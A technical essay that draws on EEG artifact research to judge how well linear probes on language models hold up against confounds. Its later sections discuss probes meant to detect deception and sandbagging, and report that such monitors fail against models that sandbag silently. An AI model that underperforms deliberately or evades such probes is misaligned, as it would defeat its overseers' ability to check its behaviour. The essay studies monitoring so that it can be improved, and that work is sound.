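Muscle activity can mislead basic research too. In many EEG experiments, high-frequency (gamma-band) power rises briefly about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. Researchers widely interpreted this burst as neurons firing in synchrony, and linked it to attention, memory, object recognition and consciousness.

Yuval-Greenberg, Tomer and colleagues (2008), in *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades*, recorded EEG and eye position together and looked at single trials. The gamma-band burst coincided with the start of tiny involuntary eye movements and came from the brief spike that accompanies each of them. After a stimulus, people make fewer of these movements for a moment and then more than usual, so in an average over many trials the extra spikes look like a brain response at 200 to 300 milliseconds.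 The burst's timing varied from trial to trial, which was a clue to its source, but earlier research had paid little attention to it.

Yuval-Greenberg and Deouell (2009) called the burst a "gamma-imposter" and urged researchers to re-evaluate earlier findings based on it. Melloni, Schwiedrzik and colleagues (2009) published a critical response in *Neuron*, and the original authors replied there. The 2008 paper's claim concerns only the brief burst in scalp recordings, and the paper acknowledges that other methods have shown neurons oscillating at gamma frequencies.

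In this case, the decisive evidence came from an eye tracker, which measured the confounding eye movements directly on every trial. A researcher who expected a high-frequency brain response at that moment had no obvious reason to reject the signal based on its frequency alone.

### Two defences that succeeded

In *EEG-based communication*, Vaughan, Miner and colleagues (1998) used direct measurement to defend a BCI. Arm and leg muscles are too far from the scalp to contaminate the electrodes. But slight, perhaps unconscious, contractions could send sensations back to the brain that weaken the mu rhythm. The electrodes would then record real brain activity in the expected place and frequency band, even though the user was controlling the cursor by tensing a limb.

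Vaughan and colleagues put electrodes on ten muscle groups in the limbs of five trained users. The average r² between muscle activity and target position was 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the brain signal that moved the cursor. Muscle activity was too weakly related to target position to account for the users' control.

Electrodes inside the brain are better protected from muscle and eye activity, but not completely. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) tested a system that let three people type by moving a cursor. Each had one or two electrode arrays in the motor cortex. For one participant, T6, the decoder used both the firing of neurons and signal power at 150 to 450 cycles per second. Earlier research had found traces of eye-muscle activity in recordings from the surface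 of the brain, so this power signal could have contained it too.

Pandarinath and colleagues gave several reasons to think T6's recordings were free of eye-muscle artifact. The artifact fades quickly with distance from the underside of the temporal lobe, and T6's array was far from there. The artifact is also very similar at points less than a centimetre apart, so subtracting the average of all channels on an array four millimetres wide should remove most of what is left.

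They also pointed to another participant, T5, whose decoder used only the firing of neurons. T5 typed 39 correct characters a minute on the faster keyboard layout, compared with T6's 32. Fast typing therefore does not require the suspect signal, but this does not establish what the signal contained in T6's case. T6's power signal also rose and fell with the firing of neurons, and differed between targets in a similar way. That is better evidence that the signal came from the brain, though T6 presumably looked at the targets, so eye movements would also have differed between targets.

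The most persuasive test removed the targets. With her eyes closed, T6 tried to move her index finger, thumb, wrist or elbow in response to sound cues. The power signal still differed between the movements, with a time course like that of the firing neurons. Eye muscles could explain this only if T6 moved her closed eyes differently for each joint, which Pandarinath and colleagues consider unlikely. An objection to one of these arguments generally doesn't affect the others, so together they make a strong case.

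### Layers and tokens are weaker guides

None of these papers discusses language models, so the parallels here are inferences. Physiologists could recognize muscle activity by its location and frequency because they could ask people to clench their jaws and see what appeared at the scalp. The nearest equivalents for a probe are the layer and token position at which it succeeds. But there seems to be no comparable catalogue of how layout, vocabulary or the source of a text affects activations across a model's layers and tokens. If a probe for deception works best at layer 20, a researcher has no standard for judging whether that is typical of deception or of one of its confounds. Token position helps little when the probe reads from the last token, because that token can carry information from the whole text.

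Researchers could start a catalogue of confound signatures in language models by changing only the layout of many texts and recording the layers and tokens where activations change. This catalogue would probably help less than the one for muscles. A forehead muscle and the sensorimotor cortex are in different places, whereas a model can represent a target and a confound in the same layer and in similar directions, as Klein found for good service and good food in restaurant reviews. Muscle signatures also varied a good deal among 25 people with roughly the same anatomy, so there is little reason to expect a signature found in one language model to hold in another.

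Token position can sometimes prove that a probe is using a confound. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a probe already separates true statements from false ones at a token before the statements begin, it must be using something in the preceding text rather than the statements' falsehood.

### Comparing a probe's hits with its misses

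The comparison of hits with misses can be applied directly to probes, because the researcher doesn't need to know what a confound looks like in the activations. The researcher labels each held-out text for both the target and the suspected confound, then checks whether the probe's mistakes are concentrated in texts where the two labels disagree.

The earlier model of activations shows what to expect, again with a confound that matches the target in 90% of texts and a noise level of 0.5. The mixed score is a + 0.8b, and the clean score uses a alone. With the threshold for "yes" halfway between the two class means, the results are:

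| | Mixed score | Clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all texts | 88% | 84% |
| Accuracy where the confound matches the target | 92% | 84% |
| Accuracy where they disagree | 56% | 84% |
| Share of hits where they disagree | 6% | 10% |
| Share of misses where they disagree | 38% | 10% |

The mixed score is more accurate overall, but it does little better than guessing on texts where the confound points to the wrong answer. These texts make up a tenth of the total but more than a third of the mixed score's misses. They are equally common among the clean score's hits and misses.

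Devbunova's test-detection probe is an extreme example, since it got nearly all the ordinary requests wrong when their layout disagreed with the target.

The check needs enough texts where the confound and the target disagree. In this example, 1,000 held-out texts would contain about 100 disagreements, and the mixed score would misclassify about 44 of them. With 100 texts there would be only about four such errors, too few to show a pattern, and if the confound always matched the target there would be none. Errors can also concentrate in the disagreements because texts that break the usual correlation may be unusual in other ways. For example, a safety test written as a casual chat may be harder to recognise because its author disguised it more carefully, and a probe that ignored layout completely might miss it too.

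## Tests with only the confound, and with the confound taken out

Two tests check for a confound more directly than comparing hits with misses does. In a confound-only test, researchers train a decoder on only the suspected confound, such as the signal from an eye electrode or the length of a text, and see how well it predicts the target. In a removal test, they take the confound out of the data and see how much accuracy is left.

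*Toward FRP-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a study of brain responses to the objects people look at, gives the usual reasoning behind the confound-only test. If eye movements were the real source of a decoder's accuracy, a classifier that receives only the eye channels should do about as well as the decoder, or better. That is true, but the converse doesn't follow. In the earlier model of activations, where the confound matches the target in 90% of texts, a decoder given only the confound is right 90% of the time, while a score that ignores the confound completely is right 84% of the time. A confound-only decoder can therefore beat one that ignores the confound, so its success shows only that the confound would have been enough to reach that accuracy.

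A removal test can run the original decoder, unchanged, on data without the confound to check whether that decoder relied on it. It can instead train a new decoder on the same data, which tests whether the data still contain information about the target but doesn't show what the original decoder used.

### Spoken words decoded from the lips

Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *How large an effect would we have seen?*, applied the confound-only test to a common way of validating speech brain-computer interfaces. Imagined speech produces no behaviour to check a decoder against, so researchers often try their method first on overt speech as a positive control, a test in which the target is known to be present. If the method can identify words people say aloud, they take this as a sign that it can find speech-related brain activity.

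The main data set contains EEG from ten people who pronounced, imagined or visualised four Spanish words for directions. Each person wore 128 electrodes on the scalp and eight external ones on the lips, around the eyes and on the earlobes. Adeika and Osuagwu trained EEGNet, a compact neural network widely used for EEG, to identify the pronounced word from different sets of electrodes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

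| Channels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two lip electrodes | 74.3% |
| All eight external electrodes | 70.7% |
| Four eye electrodes | 62.1% |
| Two earlobe electrodes | 47.7% |
| All 128 scalp electrodes | 42.3% |
| Outer rim of the scalp | 41.8% |
| Centre of the scalp, over the sensorimotor cortex | 35.1% |

A method could pass this control by picking up lip movements without detecting any brain activity. Its success with overt speech is therefore little evidence that it would work with imagined speech, where the lips hardly move. Researchers can easily make this mistake because they expect high accuracy with overt speech and so have no reason to look further. Adeika and Osuagwu themselves treated this result as a passed control for several months. Testing on healthy volunteers during development would not expose the mistake either, because they can move their lips, unlike the intended users.

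Accuracy depends on more than how much information a set of channels holds. The two lip electrodes did better than the eight external ones, which include them, probably because extra channels help a network overfit when it has only about 28 trials per word. The 128 scalp channels have the same problem, and the creators of the data set had already cleaned them of artifacts. The 32-point gap therefore shows that lip signals are enough to decode the words, but not that the scalp decoder used them. The scalp results give better evidence that it did, because electrodes on the outer rim, close to the muscles, did better than those in the centre.

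The test gave a less clear result on a second data set, recorded while people moved their mouths into position before imagining a speech sound. Accuracy rose with frequency, into the range where muscle activity dominates, but decoding from the one dedicated muscle electrode was less accurate than decoding from the scalp electrodes. Adeika and Osuagwu still suspect muscle activity, based only on the frequency pattern. When a decoder trained only on the confound fails, the result rules out only the muscles that its electrodes record.

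### Deleting a channel without deleting its signal

The second data set also shows how a removal test can go wrong. It has 68 channels, six of which record from places other than the scalp, including the eyes, the heart and a muscle. A common processing step subtracts the average of all channels from each one. Every scalp channel then contains 1/68 of the muscle signal with its sign reversed, and deleting the muscle channel does not remove that share. Muscle signals are so large that even this share can have a large effect. One measure, the coupling between two brain rhythms, distinguished imagined speech from rest with 70.5% accuracy. When Adeika and Osuagwu subtracted the average of the scalp channels alone, which removes the muscle signal exactly, accuracy fell to 50.3%.

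*Global cortical activity predicts shape of hand during grasping* reports a removal test with a better outcome. Accuracy did not change when the researchers left out the four frontal channels most affected by the eyes. This is reassuring but not decisive, because weaker eye signals also reach electrodes farther back.

Language models presumably have the same problem. Suppose a researcher hides a telltale sentence from a probe by leaving out the activations at its tokens. The activations at later tokens can still contain information from that sentence. To remove that information completely, the researcher has to delete the sentence from the text and run the model again.

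### Eyes, faces and feet

A confound may have no obvious connection with the task. Uppal, Cellier and colleagues (2025), in *EEG Blink Artifacts Can Identify Read Music in Listening and Imagery*, reanalysed EEG recordings of musicians who read one of four Bach chorales while listening to it or imagining it. They examined eight musicians and dropped two who blinked too little. For each trial, they found the other trial with the most similar blinks and guessed that the chorale was the same. Their highest accuracy was 56.8%, for one musician imagining the music, compared with about 25% by chance.

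Counting the blinks nearly always worked better than taking their timing into account. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uppal and colleagues report the best of many settings on the same trials. They see blinks as a useful extra signal for wearable devices, but a researcher who wants to decode imagined music from the brain would need to rule them out as a confound. These results don't show that earlier decoders of the same recordings used blinks.

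A brain-computer interface for the ankle passed its confound-only test. In *Brain-Computer Interface Controlled Functional Electrical Stimulation System for Ankle Movement*, Do, Wang and colleagues (2011) asked five healthy people to alternate between resting and repeatedly raising one foot. An EEG decoder detected the movement and triggered electrical stimulation that raised the other foot. For one participant, the researchers also recorded the eyes and facial muscles and trained a decoder on those signals alone. That decoder was right on 53% of 200 trials, not significantly better than chance, while the EEG decoder reached 91.9%.

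With 200 trials, the margin of error runs from about 46% to 60%, so these eye and face signals could not account for the EEG result. But the test covered only one participant, whose decoder used only frequencies below 30 cycles per second. The other four decoders also used frequencies up to 38 or 50 cycles per second, where muscle activity is a greater worry.

How well a confound decodes on its own can vary greatly between people. In *Impact of Stimulus Features on the Performance of a Gaze-Independent Brain-Computer Interface*, a decoder of eye signals averaged 63.0%, well below the EEG decoder, but two participants were above 90% and most others were near chance. EEG did better still in those two, but this doesn't rule out the confound, because scalp electrodes can pick up eye signals along with brain activity. *Single-trial classification of gait and point movement preparation from human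 EEG* leaves participants out of its averages if their eye and outer scalp channels alone decode above chance. This cautious rule may discard good recordings, because the outer electrodes also pick up brain activity.

McDermott, Raggam and colleagues (2021), in *Artifacts in EEG-Based BCI Therapies*, carried out both parts of the test. They recorded 17 people with chronic stroke who made five different movements of the hand, arm or head in virtual reality. A standard technique, independent component analysis, split each recording into components, and software labelled these as brain, muscle or eye activity. The researchers then trained separate decoders, with two methods of summarising the signals:

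| Components | Time-frequency method | Band-power method |
|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 56% | 69% |
| Muscles and eyes only | 70% | 81% |
| All | 78% | 87% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and electrodes on the arm and neck muscles gave 93%. Artifacts were more informative than brain activity, so a decoder with access to both is likely to use them. The brain-only decoders were still far above chance, which suggests that the brain signals contained information about the movements. The separation was imperfect, though. In one patient, a method that searches for the largest differences between classes found a pattern typical of eye movements in the supposedly clean data. McDermott and colleagues therefore advise against choosing features by accuracy alone, since this would favour any remaining artifacts.

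### How small an effect a decoder can find

When accuracy falls to chance after the confound is removed, the target signal may be absent, or the decoder may fail to detect it. To tell these cases apart, Adeika and Osuagwu added artificial effects of known size to real recordings. The smallest effect that a decoder detects is its detection floor.

The researchers started from trials of imagined speech, on which their decoders did no better than chance. For each word, they weakened the participant's own rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second at a slightly different place over the sensorimotor cortex. Real movement also weakens these rhythms. A 10% reduction peaked at 0.54 microvolts. They fixed their criterion in advance: mean accuracy had to reach 30.3%, at least eight of the ten participants had to be individually above chance, and a group-level test had to be significant.

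The table compares a simple linear decoder of band power, which measures how strong each rhythm is, with EEGNet.

| Peak reduction | Band power, within participants | EEGNet, within participants | EEGNet, new participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| 0.54 μV | 57.8% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| 1.08 μV | 81.7% | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| 2.16 μV | 93.0% | 25.8% | 66.2% |
| 4.31 μV | 98.1% | 28.8% | 77.2% |

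The band-power decoder met the criterion at 0.54 μV, but within participants EEGNet failed to detect an effect eight times as large. EEGNet averages its filtered signals over time, and an oscillation is above zero as much as below it, so the average stays near zero however strong the oscillation is. A different network, which squares the signal before averaging, detected the effect at 2.16 μV. With more training data, EEGNet also detected the effect at 2.16 μV. It had about 179 training trials within a participant and about 2,012 when it trained on nine people and predicted the tenth.

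Chance performance by the band-power decoder therefore makes an effect of this kind above roughly 0.54 μV unlikely, but the same result from EEGNet within participants means very little. The 0.54 μV floor applies to only one kind of effect, because the band-power decoder could not detect differences in the timing of the rhythms at any size the researchers tried.

These floors weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Adeika and Osuagwu report that nothing decodable remained in the spoken-word recordings between 8 and 30 cycles per second, the range where brain activity for movement should appear. They reached this result with EEGNet within participants, a combination that could barely detect changes in the strength of those rhythms. A band-power decoder would have been a fairer test. This problem doesn't affect the result from the lip electrodes.

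### Word counts and text length

For a language model, the counterpart of a lip electrode is a classifier that is given only the text, usually as counts of words and short phrases. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared such classifiers with probes for malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each word or phrase, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

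The malicious and harmless prompts came from different collections, so differences in wording may reflect the collection as much as the malice. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that the probes used the same words. Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence that they did. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. They also flagged most of the malicious prompts that the researchers had rewritten to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure.

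Length alone can be a strong baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined methods for detecting hallucinations, or false answers, which tended to be longer than correct ones. One method, Eigenscore, uses activations to measure how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. For a Llama model, Eigenscore had an AUROC of 0.75, the same as variation in answer length. For a Mistral model, Eigenscore had an AUROC of 0.69, and average answer length had 0.71. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 in one model and 0.89 in the other. Eigenscore is not a trained probe, but a probe trained on the same answers could rely on length just as easily.

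A simple way to remove length as a confound is to hold it roughly constant. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted outputs into four groups by length, and its activation-based detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length can't explain much of the detector's success.

Classifiers that use only word counts also often do worse than probes. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached an AUROC of 0.83 for sentiment, compared with 0.97 from activations, because a classifier that only counts words gets phrases like "not bad" wrong. For toxicity, word counts reached 0.90 with about 5,000 labelled texts but only 0.84 with 500, so a weak baseline may just need more training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that word statistics did much worse than a probe. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*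 (2026), probes for types of reasoning step did better overall than the best text classifier, but not for breaking a problem into parts, a step that models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

A harder version of the test uses texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires. On ordinary queries, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and the best text baseline scored 86.0%. On 220 queries with misleading words, the probe scored 60.5% and the text baselines scored 36% to 39%. The probe therefore captured something that the baselines missed. But its score fell 33.5 points, which suggests that the misleading words affected it too, unless these queries were harder for other reasons.

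### What a text baseline can establish

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both a text classifier and always guessing the most common class before it counts as evidence of information inside the model. This is a sensible minimum for anyone who claims that activations reveal more than the words of a prompt, but the comparison only partly carries over from brain recordings as a test for confounds.

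The baseline is easier to run on text because a researcher has every word the model received, whereas muscle activity is recorded only where there is an electrode. But words also carry the concept. A request for bomb-making instructions contains the word "bomb" because it is about bombs, whereas a lip electrode picks up almost nothing from the brain. A probe that measured harm would agree with a word counter on most such requests, so a strong text baseline doesn't prove that the probe only counts words.

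The rule would reject every probe if any text classifier could serve as the baseline. Activations depend only on the text and the model's weights, so a language model with a probe attached is itself a text classifier, and no probe can beat a baseline that includes a copy of itself. A baseline is most useful when it uses features that are plainly not the concept, such as length or layout.

A probe that beats a word counter may still rely on confounds that word counts miss, such as word order. The comparison also depends on which text the word counter is given. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes applied before a model had reasoned predicted its decision only slightly better than a classifier of the input text did. Probes applied afterwards did much better, but by then the activations also reflected the reasoning that the model had written. A word counter given that reasoning might have done as well.

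Comparing a probe with a word-count classifier on individual texts would help more than comparing their overall scores. If the probe is usually right where a well-trained word-count classifier is wrong, it can't just be relying on the same word counts.

### Taking the evidence out of the text

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models. This is far below chance (0.5), so the activations still separated the two classes, but the probe ranked them in the wrong order. At an AUROC of 0.10, the harmless prompt scores higher in 90% of pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, and reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 0.90.

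For example, a hypothetical probe could score text by the number of alarming words minus the number of technical terms, because harmless technical questions also contain a few alarming words.

| Prompt | Alarming words | Technical terms | Score | Score without alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Deleting the alarming words lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0. The negative weight on technical terms was a correction, like the one for the heartbeat in the two-channel example. With the alarming words gone, there is nothing left to correct, and this weight determines the ranking.

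Such a collapse is good evidence that a probe depended on the deleted words, but weaker evidence that it ignored intent, because deleting words can delete the intent too. "How do I build a bomb" is no longer a harmful request without its last word. *The Illusion of Intent* avoids this problem by also comparing prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* covers behaviours that a safety team would want to detect, including sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The text used to test such probes often reveals the behaviour, for example in a system prompt or in the model's written reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained model organisms (models trained to show a particular behaviour) that never put the behaviour into words. On these models, AUROC for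 sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.51 is useless against a model that sandbags silently, which is where a monitor matters most. The reason the probes failed is less certain. They may have been detecting the announcements all along, as the filtering results suggest. But a model organism also differs from a model that sandbags because its prompt tells it to. Training may have taught the model organism to give worse answers without any internal representation of doing so on purpose, or with a representation that the probes could not find. Judging the last possibility would require knowing how strong a signal must be for the probes to detect it.

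### A detection floor for probes

Adding a known direction to a model's activations could serve the same purpose as weakening a brain rhythm. This use for safety probes is inferred from the EEG work, but researchers have already tried related checks. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, intervened on activations and used linear probes to confirm that the interventions left a detectable trace. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) implanted signals of known strength in tests on vision models. In one setting, a comparison based on accuracy detected the signal in 16 of 20 runs, but it also falsely detected one in 11 of 20 runs that contained none. A detection floor therefore means little unless researchers also run the test at zero strength.

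For a language model, the researcher would take texts without the behaviour and split them at random into two groups. They would add kv to every activation vector in one group, where v is a direction of length 1 and k is the strength. They would then repeat the whole procedure that produced the chance result, including the choice of layer, at increasing values of k, starting from zero, until the probe meets a criterion fixed in advance.

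A simple case shows why the floor can be high. Suppose the activations have p components, the noise has the same standard deviation in each, and δ is the shift k divided by that standard deviation. If a researcher computes the difference of means from n texts per class, its AUROC on new texts will be roughly

AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / √(2δ² + 4p/n))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term 4p/n reflects sampling error, which affects every component of the estimated direction. With 4,096 components, the results are:

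| Shift δ | Direction known in advance | 1,000 texts per class | 100 texts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

A shift that would give an AUROC of 0.92 if the direction were known gives only 0.62 when the direction has to be estimated from 100 texts per class. Noise in real activations is far from uniform, so the floor has to be measured by injecting a shift into them rather than calculated from this formula.

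As in EEG, such a floor would apply only to one decoder and one kind of effect. A linear probe can't find a property that moves activations by v in half of the cases and by −v in the other half, because the class means stay the same. Averaging over tokens can also hide a brief signal, much as EEGNet's averaging hid the rhythm. If only 5 of 200 tokens carry a shift, averaging reduces it to one fortieth of its size but usually reduces the noise by less. The researcher should therefore inject the signal at as many tokens as the behaviour is likely to affect.

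The method also works better for new probes than for existing ones. The injection changes the output of a probe with fixed weights w by k(w·v), so the probe's floor depends on the angle between w and v. If the two are perpendicular, the probe can't detect the injection at any strength. To choose a realistic v, the researcher would have to know how the model represents the behaviour, which is what is in doubt. If a newly trained probe scores 0.51 despite a low measured floor, that is evidence that the behaviour causes no linear shift of that size, whereas the same score from a probe trained on other texts may only mean that the probe's direction doesn't match the shift.

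## Negative controls and the splitting of data

Confound-only and removal tests work only for confounds that someone has thought of. A negative control removes the target instead, so it can reveal confounds that nobody has identified. If a decoder of imagined words still works after people have stopped imagining them, something other than imagined speech must separate the classes.

Often the cause is that the test data resemble the training data. EEG trials from the same few minutes have similar slow drifts, electrode contact and background brain state. If a researcher shuffles the trials before splitting them, most test trials have close neighbours in the training set. A decoder can then give a test trial its neighbour's label without learning anything that would help with a new recording. To prevent this form of leakage, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting data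 by session, block or person.

### Imagined words after the imagining stops

In *Decoding Speech Imagery or Just Noise?* (2026), Tates, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues found that decoding accuracy exceeded the significance threshold for only 36% of participants in imagined-speech data sets, compared with 91% for imagined movement. In *Unpacking the Success of Riemannian Tangent Space Decoding for Speech Imagery*, the same team then examined one of the more successful methods. The method measures how strongly each pair of EEG channels varies together in several frequency bands, combines these covariances into one long vector, and trains a logistic regression on it with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

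The first data set came from an influential experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which 15 people imagined words or vowels in time with beeps. Each trial yielded three 1.4-second windows, each starting 0.1 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows were almost identical. When windows are randomly assigned to ten cross-validation folds, about 99% of test windows have at least one other window from the same trial in the training set. The second data set came from a 2020 BCI competition in which 15 people imagined phrases such as "hello" and "thank you". The table gives median accuracies for telling two words apart, where chance is 0.50.

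| Test | Nguyen data | Competition data |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Related segments kept together | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Half-second after imagery | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Only frequencies below 40 cycles per second | 0.74 | 0.65 |

In the Nguyen data, leakage between windows accounted for 15 points of accuracy. The remaining accuracy mostly disappeared when the task ended, so slow drift can't explain it.

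In the competition data, the decoder performed almost as well after the task as during it. Tates and colleagues conclude that the decoder exploited similarities between trials recorded close together. They could not test this properly because the organisers had shuffled the trials before publishing them. The figure of 0.73 relies on groups guessed from the published order, so leakage could still have inflated it. The decoder's performance after the task is good evidence that it did not depend on anything specific to the imagery period. It is weaker evidence of leakage, because the control window began as soon as the imagery period ended, and some imagery or muscle tension may have continued into it.

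The Nguyen data passed the negative control, but this does not show that the decoder detected inner speech. Accuracies exceeded the significance threshold only for a long word against a short one ("cooperate" and "in"), not for two short words, two long words or two vowels. A long word takes longer to imagine, and the written cue stayed on the screen throughout the period the researchers analysed. Muscle tension and responses to the cue can differ between words during the task and fade afterwards, as imagined speech would.

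The two participants with the highest accuracy each seem to illustrate a different confound. In participant 14, the most heavily weighted channels were at the front and right edge of the scalp. The signal there was stronger for "cooperate" than for "in" across a broad range of frequencies above about 20 cycles per second, as expected if muscles gradually tensed during the longer word. In participant 10, the important channels were at the back of the head, and the signals for the two words differed mostly between 5 and 10 cycles per second. This looks like visual cortex responding to the word on the screen, which would be a confound from the brain itself.

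The spectra compare the two words directly, so they are better evidence than the maps, given Haufe and colleagues' warning about weights. Only six people took part in the comparison of long and short words. The weights were concentrated at the edge of the scalp in four of them, and the other two had the lowest accuracies.

### Forty kinds of picture in forty blocks

The best-known dispute about leakage in EEG concerns an experiment by Spampinato and colleagues. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, with all 50 photographs of each kind shown in a single block. A neural network identified the kind of object from about half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Every test trial came from the same block as some of the training trials.

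Li, Johansen and colleagues showed in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (first released in 2018 as *Training on the test set?*) that the decoder could have been recognising the block. The original code reached 93.7% accuracy on the published data. It still reached 92.9% when given a single millisecond from a random moment in each trial, which is too short to capture how the brain's response to a picture unfolds. When they trained it on five people and tested it on the sixth, accuracy fell to 2.7%.

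Brain signals differ between people, so the failure on a new person is not conclusive. Li and colleagues made new recordings and trained and tested within each person. When the photographs appeared in random order, accuracy fell to chance. They then gave every trial in a block the same arbitrary label, regardless of what the photographs showed, and accuracy on unfiltered data rose to nearly 100% for some classifiers.

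Several of the original researchers replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift in unfiltered data had inflated the first result, but a newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, still reached 48.8% accuracy on data filtered to 55 to 95 Hz. They also ran a negative control on the ten-second blank screens between blocks. A decoder driven by drift should label a blank screen as the class just before or just after it. EEG-ChannelNet did so 8.1% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Palazzo and colleagues attributed Li's results to sessions of more than 23 minutes without a break, in which participants might have stopped paying attention to the pictures.

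In a rejoinder, *Confounds in the Data*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues tested EEG-ChannelNet on the original data. Its accuracy too fell to chance on new people, from 65.0% to 2.6%. They found a second confound, the time since the start of a recording. One participant had completed three runs, two of which presented the classes in the same order. On unfiltered data, a simple classifier trained on one of these two runs and tested on the other was right 33% of the time. When the order differed between runs, its accuracy was only 6% to 7%.

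Both sides therefore agree that drift inflated the original figure. The 48.8% figure is still in doubt, because its test trials came from the same blocks as its training trials. Filtering removes slow changes in voltage, but the strength of a fast rhythm can also change slowly, for example when a muscle gradually tenses. In Li's recordings, filtered to between 14 and 71 cycles per second, one network still learned the arbitrary block labels with 19% to 84% accuracy, depending on the participant. The blank-screen result counts against simple drift, but a decoder trained on responses to pictures may fail on a blank screen whatever it relies on. Palazzo and colleagues also got only chance accuracy when they showed pictures in random order, in a session half as long as Li's. They argue that random order suppresses the brain's response. That is possible, but they still have no positive result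 that avoids the confound.

### How much the split matters

How much a flawed split inflates accuracy depends on what the training and test sets share. *CoupleFlow* (2026) examined decoders that use EEG to tell which of several competing speakers a listener is attending to. Accuracy rose by 16.7 to 31.5 points when training and test windows came from the same trials, but by at most 2 points when the two sets shared stories but not trials.

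In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), which covers near-infrared recordings of blood oxygen in the brain, splitting trials into consecutive blocks instead of shuffling them made little difference. Average accuracy across 23 tasks fell from 59.9% to 58.6%. Most of the drop came from two tasks in which the mix of classes differed between recording sessions. Splitting by blocks could not fix this imbalance, because the classes still differed in when the researchers recorded them.

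Shuffled splits have also misled researchers who compare language models with brains. These researchers typically train encoders to predict brain activity from a model's activations for the same text, and treat accurate predictions as a sign that the two process language similarly. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, replaced the activations with a trivial feature that encoded only which moments were close together in time. With shuffled splits, this feature predicted brain activity better than the language models did. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* extended the criticism to more models and data sets, and found that position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did. *LITcoder* (2025) reduced the inflation in prediction accuracy by holding out continuous stretches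 of time, and reduced it further by discarding data at the boundaries.

### Keeping related texts together

A language model normally processes each text independently, so its activations don't drift from one text to the next. They may still be similar across texts that share a source, template or topic. Splitting the data by these attributes is the closest counterpart to splitting EEG data by trial or block, although this parallel is an inference.

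Suppose a collection covers 20 topics with 50 texts each. Ten topics contain only positive texts and ten only negative ones, and the activations represent the topic but nothing about the target. If the activations have thousands of components, a linear probe can almost always learn any assignment of labels to the 20 topics. It will be close to 100% accurate on a random split, because every topic appears in the training set, but only about 50% accurate on average on topics it has never seen. Li's classifiers learned arbitrary block labels in the same way.

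*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) avoided this by putting each of the 340 template contexts used to build its sentences entirely in either the training set or the test set. It also kept each pair of sentences that differed only in a demographic term, such as "man" or "woman", in the same set.

Splitting such pairs can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a data set that has two versions of each example, one with a conflict and one without. A random split often puts one version in training and the other in test, so the test text nearly matches a training text that has the opposite label. At one layer, accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, but it rose to 0.56 when both versions were kept on the same side of the split. A researcher who used the random split to choose a layer could easily have chosen a bad layer.

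The effect can be small in language models too. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes on tokens from long sequences, where neighbouring positions resemble neighbouring moments in a recording. The probes explained a median of 0.986 of the variance with a random split of positions, 0.970 with separate stretches and 0.976 with new sequences. However, for one type of sequence, only the stricter splits showed that performance fell steadily as a parameter increased.

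Grouping protects against a probe that memorises groups, but not against a confound that runs through all of them, as multiple-choice layout might.

### What random labels measure

A related worry is that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that predicted the part of speech of each word from ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be a verb and "quickly" always a noun. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

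selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

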